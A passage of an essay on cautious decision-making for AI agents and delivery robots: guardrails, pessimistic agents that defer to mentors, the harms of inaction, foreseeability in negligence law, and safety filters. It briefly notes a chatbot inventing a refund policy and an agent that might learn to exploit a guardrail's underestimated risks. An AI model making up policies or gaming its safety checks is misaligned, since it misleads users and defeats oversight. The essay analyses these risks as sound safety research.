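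Bengio and colleagues largely accept these limits and list them as open problems. They suggest training a neural network to estimate the posteriors quickly, but the network will make errors, and an agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates. Finding the plausible set is even harder. They also do not establish a limit on how far the cautious rules might overestimate harm. Their guarantee is therefore best read as describing what an ideal guardrail could do, and an engineer would still have to show that a real one comes close.

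The guardrail also needs a record of when harm has occurred. Suppose the robot has a bump sensor. The hypotheses "harm is a collision" and "harm is a collision that the sensor records" agree as long as the sensor works, so data collected during that time cannot distinguish them. With a small enough *α*, both will probably stay in the plausible set. If the collision hypothesis also treats disabling the sensor as harm, the guardrail can block the robot's first attempt to disable it. This is an advantage of the plausible-set rule over averaging, which could give that hypothesis too little weight to block the attempt.

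### An agent that plans for the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that builds caution into its choice of plan, whereas a guardrail only vets actions that something else proposes. The agent gathers world models, from most to least probable, until together they account for more than a fraction *β* of its belief. It scores each plan by the reward the plan would earn under the least favourable of those models, then picks the plan with the best score.

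Suppose that the steep path is worth 0.9 if it is wet and 0.4 if it is icy, and that a longer, flat route is worth 0.7 either way. With *β* at 0.95, the agent needs to include only the wet-path model, so it takes the steep path. With *β* at 0.995, it must also include the icy model. This lowers the steep path's score to 0.4, so the agent takes the flat route.

An agent like this avoids anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a person or a program known to be safe. At each step the agent picks one world model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and estimates how much reward the mentor would earn. If this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case score by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. It also defers whenever its own worst-case score is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually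 performs at least as well as the mentor, while the chance that it defers approaches zero.

Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. With *β* close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause such an event, even if its designers never thought of it.

Suppose the event is a delivery robot driving onto a motorway. If the agent considers a broad enough range of models, one of them, the doom model, will match the true model exactly until a robot drives onto a motorway, and then predict zero reward for ever. No observation before the event can therefore favour the true model over the doom model. If *β* is high enough to keep the doom model under consideration, the agent will score driving onto a motorway at zero, so it will choose something else or let the mentor decide.

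If the doom model has a starting probability of *w*, the theorem limits the chance of failure to at most (1 − *β*)/*w*. If *w* is one in a million, a limit of 1% requires a *β* of 0.99999999. The agent must then plan for the worst case among nearly all the possibilities it considers.

The theorem also assumes that the true model is among those the agent considers, and its guarantee lapses once the event has happened. If a robot has already bumped into a pedestrian, the guarantee doesn't cover it happening again. The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so if no robot or mentor has ever called an ambulance, a sufficiently pessimistic robot will probably not be the first to do so.

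In a post with the same title as the paper, Cohen (writing as michaelcohen, 2020) called the agent "definitely not tractable" and was unsure how useful it would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah noted that such an agent might always defer to its mentor, which would make it useless. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their own agent can at least outperform a poor mentor. If heads gives twice as much reward as tails and the mentor chooses by flipping a coin, the agent learns to choose heads more often.

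### How much help a cautious agent needs

Plaut and colleagues study how often an agent must ask for help if it starts without a list of possible worlds. They score the agent by its chance of avoiding catastrophe across all its steps, which is the product of its chances at each one.

Their agent can assume that an action the mentor considers right in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. This assumption is not enough in general, because in the worst case an agent either keeps asking for help at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would never have caused one. Cohen and Hutter's agent can stop asking because its list of possible worlds already includes the true one.

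The result improves if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough for standard methods to learn. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for this case that doesn't need to calculate posteriors. Its extra risk over the mentor's shrinks towards zero, and so does the share of decisions on which it asks for help. The comparison puts the agent and the mentor in the same sequence of situations, so it doesn't penalise an agent for getting into a dangerous situation that the mentor would have avoided. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents whose actions change their surroundings permanently.

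These guarantees are probably more practical for a delivery robot than the Bayesian ones, because a company can hire remote operators but can't list every possible street. The robot still has to notice that a situation is unfamiliar, and an operator has to answer in time. An operator could judge whether a path looks icy, but an eight-second handover, like the self-driving car's described earlier, would be too slow in an emergency.

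### When doing nothing causes harm

In the slot-machine experiment, if the guardrail rejects every lever, the game ends and nobody is hurt. But if a robot in a street has every move rejected by its guardrail, it is left standing there, which has its own risks.

Strict rules can also keep an agent from learning that it is being too cautious. If the guardrail never lets the robot onto the path, the robot will never collect evidence that the path is safe. The test descents solved this problem because they took place when a skid could not hurt anyone. When no harmless test is possible, Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor might demonstrate safe behaviour.

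If the robot at the top of the path is carrying groceries, waiting for the ice to melt does little more than delay the delivery. Suppose instead that it is carrying an adrenaline injector to someone having a severe allergic reaction, and that waiting gives that person a 0.05 chance of dying.

| | Average risk | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| Go down the path | 0.006 | 0.5 |
| Wait | 0.05 | 0.05 |

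With a limit of 0.01, the average-risk rule permits going down and forbids waiting. The worst-case rule forbids both, which leaves the robot with no permitted action. If the robot instead picks the option with the lower worst-case risk, it waits, and accepts a 0.05 chance of a death to avoid an unlikely collision. Even if a collision were as bad as a death, the average-risk rule would favour going unless the probability of ice was above about 10%. A collision with a small robot is usually much less serious than a death, which strengthens the case for going.

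A guardrail that checks only the proposed action would not compare it with waiting. It would block the descent because of a possible collision on the path, without counting the risk to the patient. The worst case for waiting may also be higher than 0.05, for instance if no ambulance is on its way. Any rule for judging actions should therefore also apply to waiting, with an equally careful search for hypotheses under which it causes harm.

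*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial solution, a guardrail for an AI system that answers questions. The guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the odds of harm too much compared with staying silent. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 0.01 to 0.02, for example, roughly doubles the odds. LawZero, the research organisation behind the work, also wants to use the guardrail to block harmful actions by other AI systems. If the robot used the same test, it could go down the path with the injector, because going lowers the average risk from 0.05 to 0.006.

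But this test never requires the system to act. It measures danger as the increase in risk over staying silent, so a system that never answers counts as perfectly safe, even when someone needs the answer. The paper acknowledges that its method assumes silence is the conservative choice. It calls for a separate analysis where silence is itself risky, and a cautious default action where the guardrail controls actions. Its safety theorem also does not establish whether the available data are enough to recognise the relevant hazards, so the problem of the missing hypothesis remains.

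Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If each answer raised the odds of harm by 1% and the effects compounded, 500 answers would raise the odds about 145-fold, although each answer might pass the test. The paper therefore separately limits the total increase in risk, but designers have to check or assume that a given system stays within that limit.

Doing nothing is a safe default when the situation will stay harmless without the agent, as with a robot parked in its depot or, usually, a program drafting a report that nobody needs urgently. It is dangerous when someone depends on the agent, as a patient depends on a ventilator, or when the agent is already in the way. For a delivery robot, stopping is safe on the pavement but becomes dangerous within seconds when the robot starts to cross a road.

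Caution is therefore most useful before the robot enters the road, when a strict rule only delays a parcel and the robot can give weight to quite unlikely dangers. Once it is in the road, every option carries some risk, and a strict limit may forbid them all. The robot then needs to compare the options and take the least dangerous, even if its risk is above the company's limit.

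## What can be asked of an agent that could not have known

A robot can take the least dangerous option and still hurt somebody. Suppose the delivery robot carries the adrenaline injector down the steep path, skids on ice, and breaks a man's leg. Someone who judges the choice by its results may call it a mistake, but it was right given what the robot had reason to believe, because ice was unlikely and waiting put the patient in more danger.

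### A choice known not to be the best

These two standards can conflict even before anyone knows the result. The philosopher Frank Jackson showed this in 1991 with a case in which a doctor must choose between three drugs. (Smith, in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, also credits a 1980 book by Donald Regan.) One drug is sure to cure the patient but has unpleasant side effects. One of the other two would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. Feldman (2006) assigns numbers to the case in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*.

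| Choice | Possible results | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Either uncertain drug | +100 or −100, equally likely | 0 |
| Safe drug | +75 | 75 |
| No drug | −50 | −50 |

If the right choice is the one with the best result, the doctor should prescribe whichever uncertain drug is the complete cure. But she cannot tell which one that is, so her evidence supports the safe drug, even though she is certain that one of the others would do better. Choosing the drug most likely to be best doesn't help her either. Each uncertain drug has an even chance of being the best and the safe drug has none, so if she followed that rule, she would gamble with the patient's life.

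A robot passing a parked van may not be able to tell whether a child is about to run out from behind it. If nobody is there, it would do best to keep its speed, and if a child is about to run out, it would do best to stop. Slowing to a crawl isn't the best choice in either case, but it may well be the right one when the robot can't tell which case it is in. A company that rated each trip only by how it ended would give its top rating to a robot that passed the van at full speed and met nobody. Results eventually reveal a bad policy, but if the policy causes one accident in 100,000 trips, the company needs about 300,000 trips for a 95% chance of seeing even one.

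The evidence used to judge an agent has to include what the agent could easily have found out. Otherwise a robot that never pointed its camera at the path would always have an excuse for not knowing what was there.

Judging an act by its results is also harder than it seems. To say that the robot should have waited, we need to know what would have happened if it had. Hajek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that judging acts by their actual results assumes a doubtful view of such questions. If chance partly determines where a wheel slips, there may be no fact about exactly how the other choice would have gone. One remedy Hajek considers is to look only at short-term consequences, described in fairly general terms.

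### Effects that nobody can trace

Looking only at the short term leaves out nearly everything an act causes. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman based an argument against consequentialism on this, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* set out in steps. Some acts affect which people will ever exist. If the robot delays a commuter by ten seconds, she may miss her train, get home late and conceive a different child from the one she would have had. Many important acts and a great many trivial ones have effects of this kind. Their consequences spread through history in ways nobody can trace, and the foreseeable part is "a drop in the ocean". Lenman concludes that consequentialism can't guide us, because we have almost no idea which acts have the best results.

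Feldman imagines a doctor who prescribes aspirin. A series of small accidents then leads the patient and his wife to have a child who grows up to be as bad as Hitler. One of that child's victims would otherwise have become even worse.

The usual reply is that unknown effects cancel out in expectation. Suppose that delaying the commuter will eventually make the world either a million units better or a million units worse, with equal probability, so the expected effect is zero. If stopping for her also saves her from a bruise that counts as one unit of harm, stopping is better by one unit in expectation. The actual effects won't cancel, because the delay will turn out either good or bad, but the robot has no reason to expect one more than the other. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum with the same title as Lenman's paper, defends ordinary judgments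 of expected value in this way.

Hilary Greaves accepted this reply in 2016 for what she called simple cases, where the evidence gives no reason to favour one possibility over its opposite. In complex cases, there are reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves finds the problem especially pressing for people trying to choose the most effective way to do good.

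A city that replaces its delivery vans with robots faces a complex case. Having fewer vans should reduce road deaths, but some old people may become lonely if they make fewer trips to the shops, and the robots' success may encourage more harmful uses of the same technology. These effects are not symmetrical, so treating them as equally likely and equally large would be arbitrary.

Yim (2019) argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse than Greaves believes. The line is certainly hard to draw. Saving a child from a car looks simple, but a child who lives will probably have descendants, and people disagree about whether a larger population is good.

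In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) is more optimistic, arguing on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others. A rough calculation shows how a small benefit could outweigh large random effects when an act is repeated often enough. Suppose each considerate act does one unit of good on average, while its untraceable effects add or subtract about 1,000 units at random. Over 100 acts, the benefit is 100 units and the random effects typically total about 10,000. Over 100 million acts, the benefit is 100 million units and the random effects typically total only about 10 million, because they partly offset one another. This result is encouraging for designers because their robots repeat the same policy many times. However, it holds only if the hidden effects are independent and average zero, so it doesn't resolve the complex cases.

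The robot can therefore reasonably ignore the commuter's descendants when making a single delivery. The city and the company have a harder problem when they decide whether to use robots at all.

### A standard for judging and a procedure for deciding

Many consequentialists give Lenman a different answer, that consequentialism is a *criterion of rightness*, which states what makes an act right, and not a *decision procedure* for choosing one. On this view, an act can be right because of its results even if nobody could have predicted them. In *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, Dorsey (2012) compares Lenman's argument to scepticism about the outside world. If our inability to refute the sceptic doesn't show that there is no outside world, our ignorance of an act's distant effects doesn't show that they are irrelevant to whether it is right.

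People still need some way to choose, and philosophers often suggest maximising expected utility. Feldman objects that this is even harder than finding the act with the best results. A real doctor would have to list her options, and American doctors can prescribe at least 24,000 drugs, which gives about 288 million possible pairs. For each option she would have to list every possible outcome and give each one a value and a probability before she could calculate the expected utility. To consider only the most important options and outcomes, she would need some way to know which those were.

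A robot's planning program can do this arithmetic many times a second only because its designers have already supplied a short list of moves, a scale of harms, a time limit and a model that produces probabilities. The designers therefore still face Feldman's problem, although they have months to work on it rather than the minutes the doctor has. If they forgot the horn, or left out the wet leaves that make two safeguards fail together, the program will still run smoothly but may give a bad answer.

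A robot can't run a criterion of rightness, so the designer also has to write a procedure. But the criterion is useful for choosing between procedures. Designers can run two programs through a million simulated crossings, with a record of what is behind every van, and count the injuries under each program. Neither program needs access to that record. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality compares programs in the same way.

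The program that does best in the simulator may not calculate harm at all. A rule such as "slow to a crawl beside parked vans" might cause fewer injuries than an elaborate estimate of expected harm that sometimes arrives late. Stenseke notes that an agent can sometimes do better by one moral theory's standard if it makes its decisions by another. However, the simulator includes only the effects built into it, so it can compare programs by the injuries they cause at the kerb but not by the loneliness of people who no longer go to the shops.

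### What a limit excuses

Besides the complexity results described earlier, Stenseke proposes a *Moral Tractability Thesis*. One part holds that if a moral theory is meant to guide an agent, the agent should have the resources to follow it. Another part holds that if an agent had enough time, memory and knowledge to make a decent choice and still made a bad one, that is a reason to hold it responsible. If it lacked one of these, the bad choice may reflect a lack of competence.

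The thesis uses a looser definition of "tractable" than usual, under which a problem may become very slow to solve as one quantity grows, provided that quantity stays small in practice. For example, suppose a calculation takes 2<sup>*k*</sup> × *n* steps, where *k* is the number of pedestrians and *n* is the number of points on the robot's map. With 1,000 points and five pedestrians it takes 32,000 steps, which is easy. With 50 pedestrians it takes about 10<sup>18</sup>, so it would be unreasonable to demand that the robot do the calculation in a crowd. Stenseke accepts that an analysis of a self-driving car's moral competence reveals little unless it is based on that car's abilities, and that a classroom robot needs different abilities from a car in fast traffic.

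The thesis is related to the old principle that "ought" implies "can", which says that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. The philosopher Elinor Mason argues that an action's being possible is not enough to show that a person can do it. In her example, a beginner playing the chess champion Anatoly Karpov is physically able to make a series of moves that would beat him, but it would be absurd to blame her for losing. Similarly, the robot could have turned its wheels in a direction that would have missed the child, but it had no way to know which direction that was.

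This excuses the robot's choice at that moment, but not the company that sent it out. A driver who has fallen asleep cannot brake, but he could have stopped for the night an hour earlier. The company also had months to buy a better sensor, choose a quieter route or keep the robot indoors. If duties depended only on what the machine could do, a company could reduce what anyone may ask of its robots by buying cheaper processors. The tractability thesis is a reasonable test of the robot's decision, but a test of the decision to deploy it has to consider what the company was able to do.

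In 2014, Miles Brundage argued that machine ethics, the attempt to build moral standards into machines, cannot guarantee good conduct, partly because computers have limited resources. Stenseke cites Brundage among several writers who conclude that developers should aim for the best possible behaviour within those limits. The lack of a guarantee is a weak objection to using robots, because we also rely on surgeons and car brakes without one. A more important question is how often the robot will hurt people compared with the vans it replaces and with any safer robot the company could afford. If a robot running its best possible program still hits children, the company should not be using it, even though the robot has done all anyone could ask of it.

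### Whose foresight the law counts

Courts have long had to decide what people should have foreseen. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, explains how they do this in American negligence law, which lets people claim compensation from someone whose carelessness injured them. The injured person has to show that they were injured, that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach in fact caused the injury, and that the connection was close enough for liability to be fair (*proximate cause*). Foreseeability can matter to duty, breach and proximate cause.

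To decide whether a defendant breached a duty of care, a jury considers what a reasonable person in the same position would have known at the time, how likely and how severe the harm was, and what precautions were available. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a comparison between the cost of a precaution and the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose the delivery company could fit a second camera to each of its 1,000 robots for a total of $200,000. If the cameras would remove a 1 in 20 chance of a $10 million injury, they would prevent $500,000 in expected harm, and leaving them out looks careless.

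The defendant in such a case is a person or a company, not the robot. Rane notes in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that courts have been unsympathetic to the idea that an AI system is responsible for itself. Air Canada, for example, had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot made up. Punishing a chatbot serves no useful purpose, and excusing its maker would remove the maker's reason to be careful.

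Rane argues that the makers' foresight should count, not the users'. People predict one another by imagining what others think and want, and they do the same with a machine that talks fluently, although it may behave in ways no person would. For example, when Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small shop, Claude stocked it with tungsten cubes. Makers can discover such tendencies by testing, but they currently have little incentive to look for them or publish them. In a lawsuit over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot, Tesla argued that the driver should have been watching the road and intervened. Rane writes that the jury was unconvinced, but it put most of the blame on the driver and a third on Tesla.

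Rane wants to change makers' incentives by having courts presume that AI systems are less predictable than people and unsuitable for decisions that could seriously harm someone. A maker could overturn these presumptions with published studies of the system's behaviour, independent tests in realistic conditions, and data that others can check. Each new use of the system would require a fresh review. Testing would then help a maker in court, whereas now it may mainly produce evidence that the maker knew of a danger.

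Rane is wrong that the leading companies publish no such tests, because they report them in their system cards. The presumption against risky uses also leaves out harm by inaction, such as a patient dying because no robot brought the medicine. But the general idea is sound, because a parent at the kerb has no practical way to learn how a robot responds to a ball.

Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies each know part of the danger. The developer of a delivery robot's model may know that the model sometimes mistakes ice for water, while the delivery company knows that one of its routes ends in a steep path outside a school. Neither company could predict an accident from what it knows alone. A rule that counted only what each company knew might excuse both, so each needs a duty to tell the other what it knows or to ask what the other knows. If a developer's model card bars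 uses in which a malfunction could injure someone, as Google DeepMind's does for its robot-control model, a company that ignores that restriction will struggle to argue that an injury was unforeseeable.

### How specific a foreseen harm must be

Almost any accident is foreseeable in general terms but not in detail. It is obvious that a robot might hit a pedestrian, but nobody could have predicted that this robot would mistake the reflection of a shop sign for a clear path on a wet Tuesday. The outcome of a case may therefore depend on how precisely the court describes the harm.

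The best-known American case is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* from 1928. A railway guard accidentally knocked loose a passenger's package, and the fireworks inside exploded, injuring Helen Palsgraf some distance away. Judge Cardozo held for the majority that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen danger to a person standing where she was. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to everyone else, and that foreseeability matters only to proximate cause. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists, but most state courts still do.

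Abungu describes how unforeseeability could defeat a claim against an AI developer. Suppose a hospital uses an autonomous agent to schedule operations, and the agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and he dies as a result. The developer argues that the error came from an unexpected interaction between its planning software and the hospital's data, which no reasonable developer could have anticipated. In states such as New York, where judges examine the details of each case when deciding whether the defendant owed a duty, that argument could end the lawsuit before a jury hears it.

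Abungu proposes that a broad category should be enough at this stage. A developer would owe a duty to anyone who suffers a personal injury through the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of its agent, where *misalignment* means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. The jury would still decide whether the developer had been careless and whether the injury was too remote. Breach already works at this level of generality. If two friends drive home equally drunk and one hits a letterbox while the other kills two teenagers, they are equally negligent because they created the same risks.

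Abungu's main reason is that developers chose to make their systems hard to predict. They preferred complex models that perform better to simpler ones that people can inspect, so they shouldn't benefit in court from the resulting opacity. This argument is persuasive when the model itself does something strange, as in the hospital. It is less persuasive when the uncertainty comes from the world, because a simple, transparent program can't detect what is behind a van either. A transparent model that is less accurate might also injure more people.

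The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating have objected more generally to deciding whether a duty exists without considering foreseeability. They argue that making people liable for harms they couldn't foresee is unlikely to make them more careful. Abungu replies that foreseeability still limits liability at later stages of the analysis, that compensating victims is worthwhile in itself, and that the threat of a lawsuit may push developers towards more transparent designs.

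A large fleet weakens the objection further, because a company can foresee how many injuries its robots will cause without knowing who will be hurt or how. Suppose 10,000 robots each pass 100 people a day, and each encounter has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing an injury. The company should expect an injury about every ten days, and it can use that estimate to compare the cost of slower robots with the injuries they would prevent.

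## Designs that need less foresight

A company that can estimate how many people its robots will injure can also build robots whose safety depends on fewer predictions. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) made an early attempt at this for planning programs by replacing the general idea of harm with a list of conditions that people write in advance.

### Listing what the agent must leave alone

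The list contains *dont-disturb* conditions, which the agent must never make false, and *restore* conditions, which it may make false while it works but must make true again by the time it finishes. Dont-disturb conditions override orders, and orders override restore conditions. An agent will therefore refuse an order that it can carry out only by deleting irreplaceable files, but it will obey one that requires leaving a gate open.

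In Weld and Etzioni's example, someone tells a software agent to free some disk space. A dont-disturb condition requires every file either to stay on the disk or to have a copy on tape. The planner considers deleting a file called paper.tex. Before it adds any action to a plan, it compares each effect of the action with each condition, and here it finds that the deletion would break the condition if there is no copy on tape. It then has four options:

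- Ignore the conflict, if the effect was already true before the agent started.
- Prevent the circumstances in which the action has the bad effect, if it has that effect only sometimes.
- Satisfy the condition in another way, in this case by copying the file to tape first.
- Leave the action out and look for another.

The file exists and deletion always removes it, so the planner must either copy the file or leave it alone.

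Checking a plan against a set of conditions takes little computation. A plan of 20 actions with five effects each, checked against 100 conditions of three terms, needs about 30,000 comparisons. Finding the least harmful plan, by contrast, could require examining every possible plan. The conditions can still slow planning, because ruling out actions may make a workable plan take longer to find.

The method can't protect anything that nobody listed. Weld and Etzioni imagine a robot that fills a pothole and leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A restore condition would prevent this, but somebody has to think of including it. The list also handles used-up resources badly, because finding the plan that uses the least may again require examining every plan. An agent can satisfy every dont-disturb condition by doing nothing. Weld and Etzioni considered extending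 the conditions to cover harm that other people are about to cause, but feared that the agent would neglect its work to keep looking for dangers it might prevent.

They also assume that the agent knows the complete state of the world, that nothing else changes it, and that every action has a predictable effect. A disk that nobody else is using comes close to meeting these assumptions. On a street, other people's actions can put a robot on course for a collision.

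### Positions with no way out

In *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, Fraichard (2007) sets three requirements for a robot deciding where to move. The robot has to consider its own speed and brakes, the future movements of everything around it, and the whole future instead of a fixed number of seconds.

Suppose a delivery robot is travelling at two metres a second and can change its speed by two metres a second every second. It needs *v*²/2*a*, or one metre, to stop. If another robot is coming towards it at the same speed in a narrow passage and will not stop, the first robot has to brake and then reverse until it is backing away just as fast. That requires a gap of (*v* + *v<sub>b</sub>*)²/2*a*, or four metres. A robot that treats the other one as stationary will start braking far too late. At three metres a collision is already certain, but it is more than half a second away, so a robot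 that looks only half a second ahead will not detect it.

Fraichard uses the term *inevitable collision state* for a state from which every course a robot could take ends in a collision. *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, two metres from a wall. If its brakes slow it by eight metres per second every second, it would need 48 metres to stop, compared with half a metre at 10 kilometres an hour.

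A robot that stays out of these states always has at least one course that avoids a collision, provided its information is right. But to identify these states, it has to know how everyone nearby will move, indefinitely far into the future. Fraichard found that the navigation methods of several real robots, including museum guides in the United States and Europe, each violated at least one of the three requirements. The robots had still worked in crowds without any noticeable collisions. He suggests that this was only because people got out of the way, and that there might have been collisions if the visitors had been blind.

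*Motion Safety with People* concludes that nobody can guarantee there will be no collisions when robots share a space with people. Designers can either minimise the risk or guarantee something weaker. In *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*, Fraichard and Bouraine choose *passive motion safety*, which guarantees that if a collision is inevitable, the robot will be at rest when it happens.

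A robot needs much less foresight if it only has to be at rest before anyone can reach it. It has to look ahead only until it has stopped, and it can assume that someone may run out from any place it cannot see, without estimating how likely that is. Suppose it takes 0.2 seconds to detect a child and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. A child who runs out at 3 metres a second from behind a van one metre away will reach the robot in a third of a second. To be at rest by then, the robot must pass the van at no more than about 0.27 metres a second. If it passes three metres from the van, it can travel at up to 1.6 metres a second.

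A cyclist can still ride into a stationary robot. The guarantee also covers only the robot's decisions, and Fraichard notes that failed brakes, software bugs and sensors that miss people can cause collisions.

### Keeping a fallback at every step

The same idea works for any agent with a prepared fallback action. The argument has four steps:

1. Before it sets off, the robot has a fallback that it has already checked, such as braking to a stop on the pavement. The fallback harms nobody on the way and ends in a state where the robot can safely stay.
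2. Before each move, the robot checks whether it would still have a fallback afterwards.
3. If it would, it makes the move, and the new fallback replaces the old one.
4. If it would not, or if it runs out of time to check, it carries out the fallback it already has.

After every step, the robot either has a new fallback or is partway through the old one. By induction, it has a safe course available throughout the trip. At two metres a second, it predicts only its next move and the one second it would then take to stop. With five possible moves, it checks five short futures instead of the 95 trillion plans that cover ten seconds.

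If limited computing power keeps the robot from finding a fallback that exists, it stops unnecessarily and the parcel is late, but nobody gets hurt. The program that proposes the moves can be slow, badly trained or impossible to inspect, because safety depends only on the check.

The argument depends on three assumptions, one of which is that the robot's model is correct. If wet leaves double the robot's stopping distance, the fallback it checked will not go as the model predicted.

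Another assumption is that disturbances have a known maximum size. If a gust can push the robot up to 10 centimetres sideways while it brakes, the robot can keep 10 centimetres clear on each side. If a gust could push it any distance, no margin would be large enough.

The fallback must also end somewhere safe, which is the hardest requirement to meet in traffic. A robot crossing a road has to be able to reach a pavement. Crossing seven metres at two metres a second takes 3.5 seconds, during which a car at 14 metres a second travels 49 metres. The robot may therefore start only if it can see at least 49 metres of empty road. If a parked van hides everything beyond 20 metres, it has to cross somewhere else. Even on a suitable road, a fallback manoeuvre can itself cause an accident, as has happened with driverless cars.

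### Shields and safety filters

Engineers can put this check between an untrusted program and the motors. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes a *shield*, which monitors the actions a program proposes as it runs and overrides them only if they would lead to a violation of a formal requirement. The shield works without any information about how the program chose the action.

In the experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), programs that learned by trial and error did at least as well with a shield as without one, and most learned better with it. The main drawback is that someone has to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. A shield therefore still depends on foresight, but its model can omit anything irrelevant to the safety requirement.

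A *predictive safety filter* looks for a fallback while the machine is moving. The method in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) searches for a short plan that begins with the proposed action and ends in a set of states known to be safe. If it finds one, the machine takes the action. Otherwise, as *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains, the filter changes the action as little as possible. For example, it might reduce a proposed speed of two metres a second to 1.4. If the filter finds no new plan, the machine follows the rest of its previous plan into the safe set, where a simple controller keeps it.

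The filter can always continue in this way if the safe set is *invariant*, meaning that a machine inside it can stay inside indefinitely. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) proves this for machines with linear equations of motion and bounded disturbances. For example, suppose a ten-step plan ends with the robot parked. After the robot takes one step, nine remain, and adding a step in which it stays parked makes another ten-step plan.

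The safe set can be very small, such as "stationary on the pavement", because the search finds all the other states from which the robot can reach it. This search takes a lot of computation. A method that takes less simulates a single fixed fallback, such as full braking, and checks whether it works. This method will stop the robot in some situations where swerving would have been safe. A *control barrier function* tests a single condition on the next step, but somebody has to work out the whole safe region beforehand.

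A disturbance larger than the designers assumed can leave the filter with no plan that keeps the machine within its safety limits. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) points out that relaxing the limits until a plan appears does not necessarily bring the machine back within them. The paper adds a second calculation that steers the machine back towards states where the filter works. This is a sensible precaution, but the machine has already broken its safety limits by the time it needs the second calculation.

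### Paying for slow thinking with distance

Cars drive too fast and too close together for anyone to guarantee that they will never collide. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, observe that a car surrounded by others cannot escape if one of them swerves into it, and that it could avoid such positions only by staying parked. The three researchers, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, instead wanted a car that never *causes* an accident. Their model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, expresses the legal duty of care as formulas.

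The simplest formula gives the distance a car must keep from the one in front. It assumes that the leader may brake as hard as it can at any moment. The following car takes some time to respond, may be accelerating during that time, and then brakes with at least a certain force. If *v* is the follower's speed, *u* the leader's speed, *ρ* the response time, *a* the follower's greatest acceleration, *b* its least braking and *B* the leader's greatest braking, the gap must be at least

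*vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

The first two terms add up to the distance the follower covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the leader's braking distance. If the total is negative, any gap is enough. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second, about 45 miles an hour. The follower can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the leader brakes at up to 8 m/s².

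| Response time | Distance before braking | Follower's braking distance | Leader's braking distance | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 m | 50 m | 25 m | 25 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 10.4 m | 57.8 m | 25 m | 43 m |
| 1 second | 21.5 m | 66.1 m | 25 m | 63 m |
| 2 seconds | 46 m | 84.5 m | 25 m | 106 m |

Increasing the response time from half a second to a full second adds 19 metres to the gap a car needs. The car travels 10 of those metres during the extra half second, and it needs the other 9 because it brakes later and from a higher speed. If cars are five metres long, the slower response also reduces a lane's capacity from about 1,500 cars an hour to about 1,070. A car whose computer responded instantly would still need a gap of 25 metres because its brakes are weaker than those of the car ahead.

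The proof that the follower never hits the leader also uses induction. A collision can happen only after the gap falls below the safe distance, and the formula makes that distance long enough for the follower to respond and brake. The follower doesn't have to predict whether the leader will brake. It can also treat each nearby car separately and obey the strictest limit, so 20 cars take about 20 times as much computation as one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains a computer-checked proof that the model prevents collisions along the direction of travel, and converts the model into code in a way that preserves the proof.

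Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prefer a proof to test driving partly because testing would take too many miles. They calculate that demonstrating a rate of one fatality per billion hours would require about 30 billion miles of driving, and they say the testing would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

But the proof holds only if the numbers in the formula are right. If the leader hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, the car with the half-second response needs 68 metres, not 43. If wet leaves halve the follower's braking while the leader is still on dry road, the follower needs 101 metres. Planning for every leader to stop dead would be safer, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that traffic could not then flow normally. They want regulators to set the assumptions, which seems right, because more cautious assumptions reduce crashes but also reduce how much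 traffic the roads can carry.

### Undoing a software agent's actions

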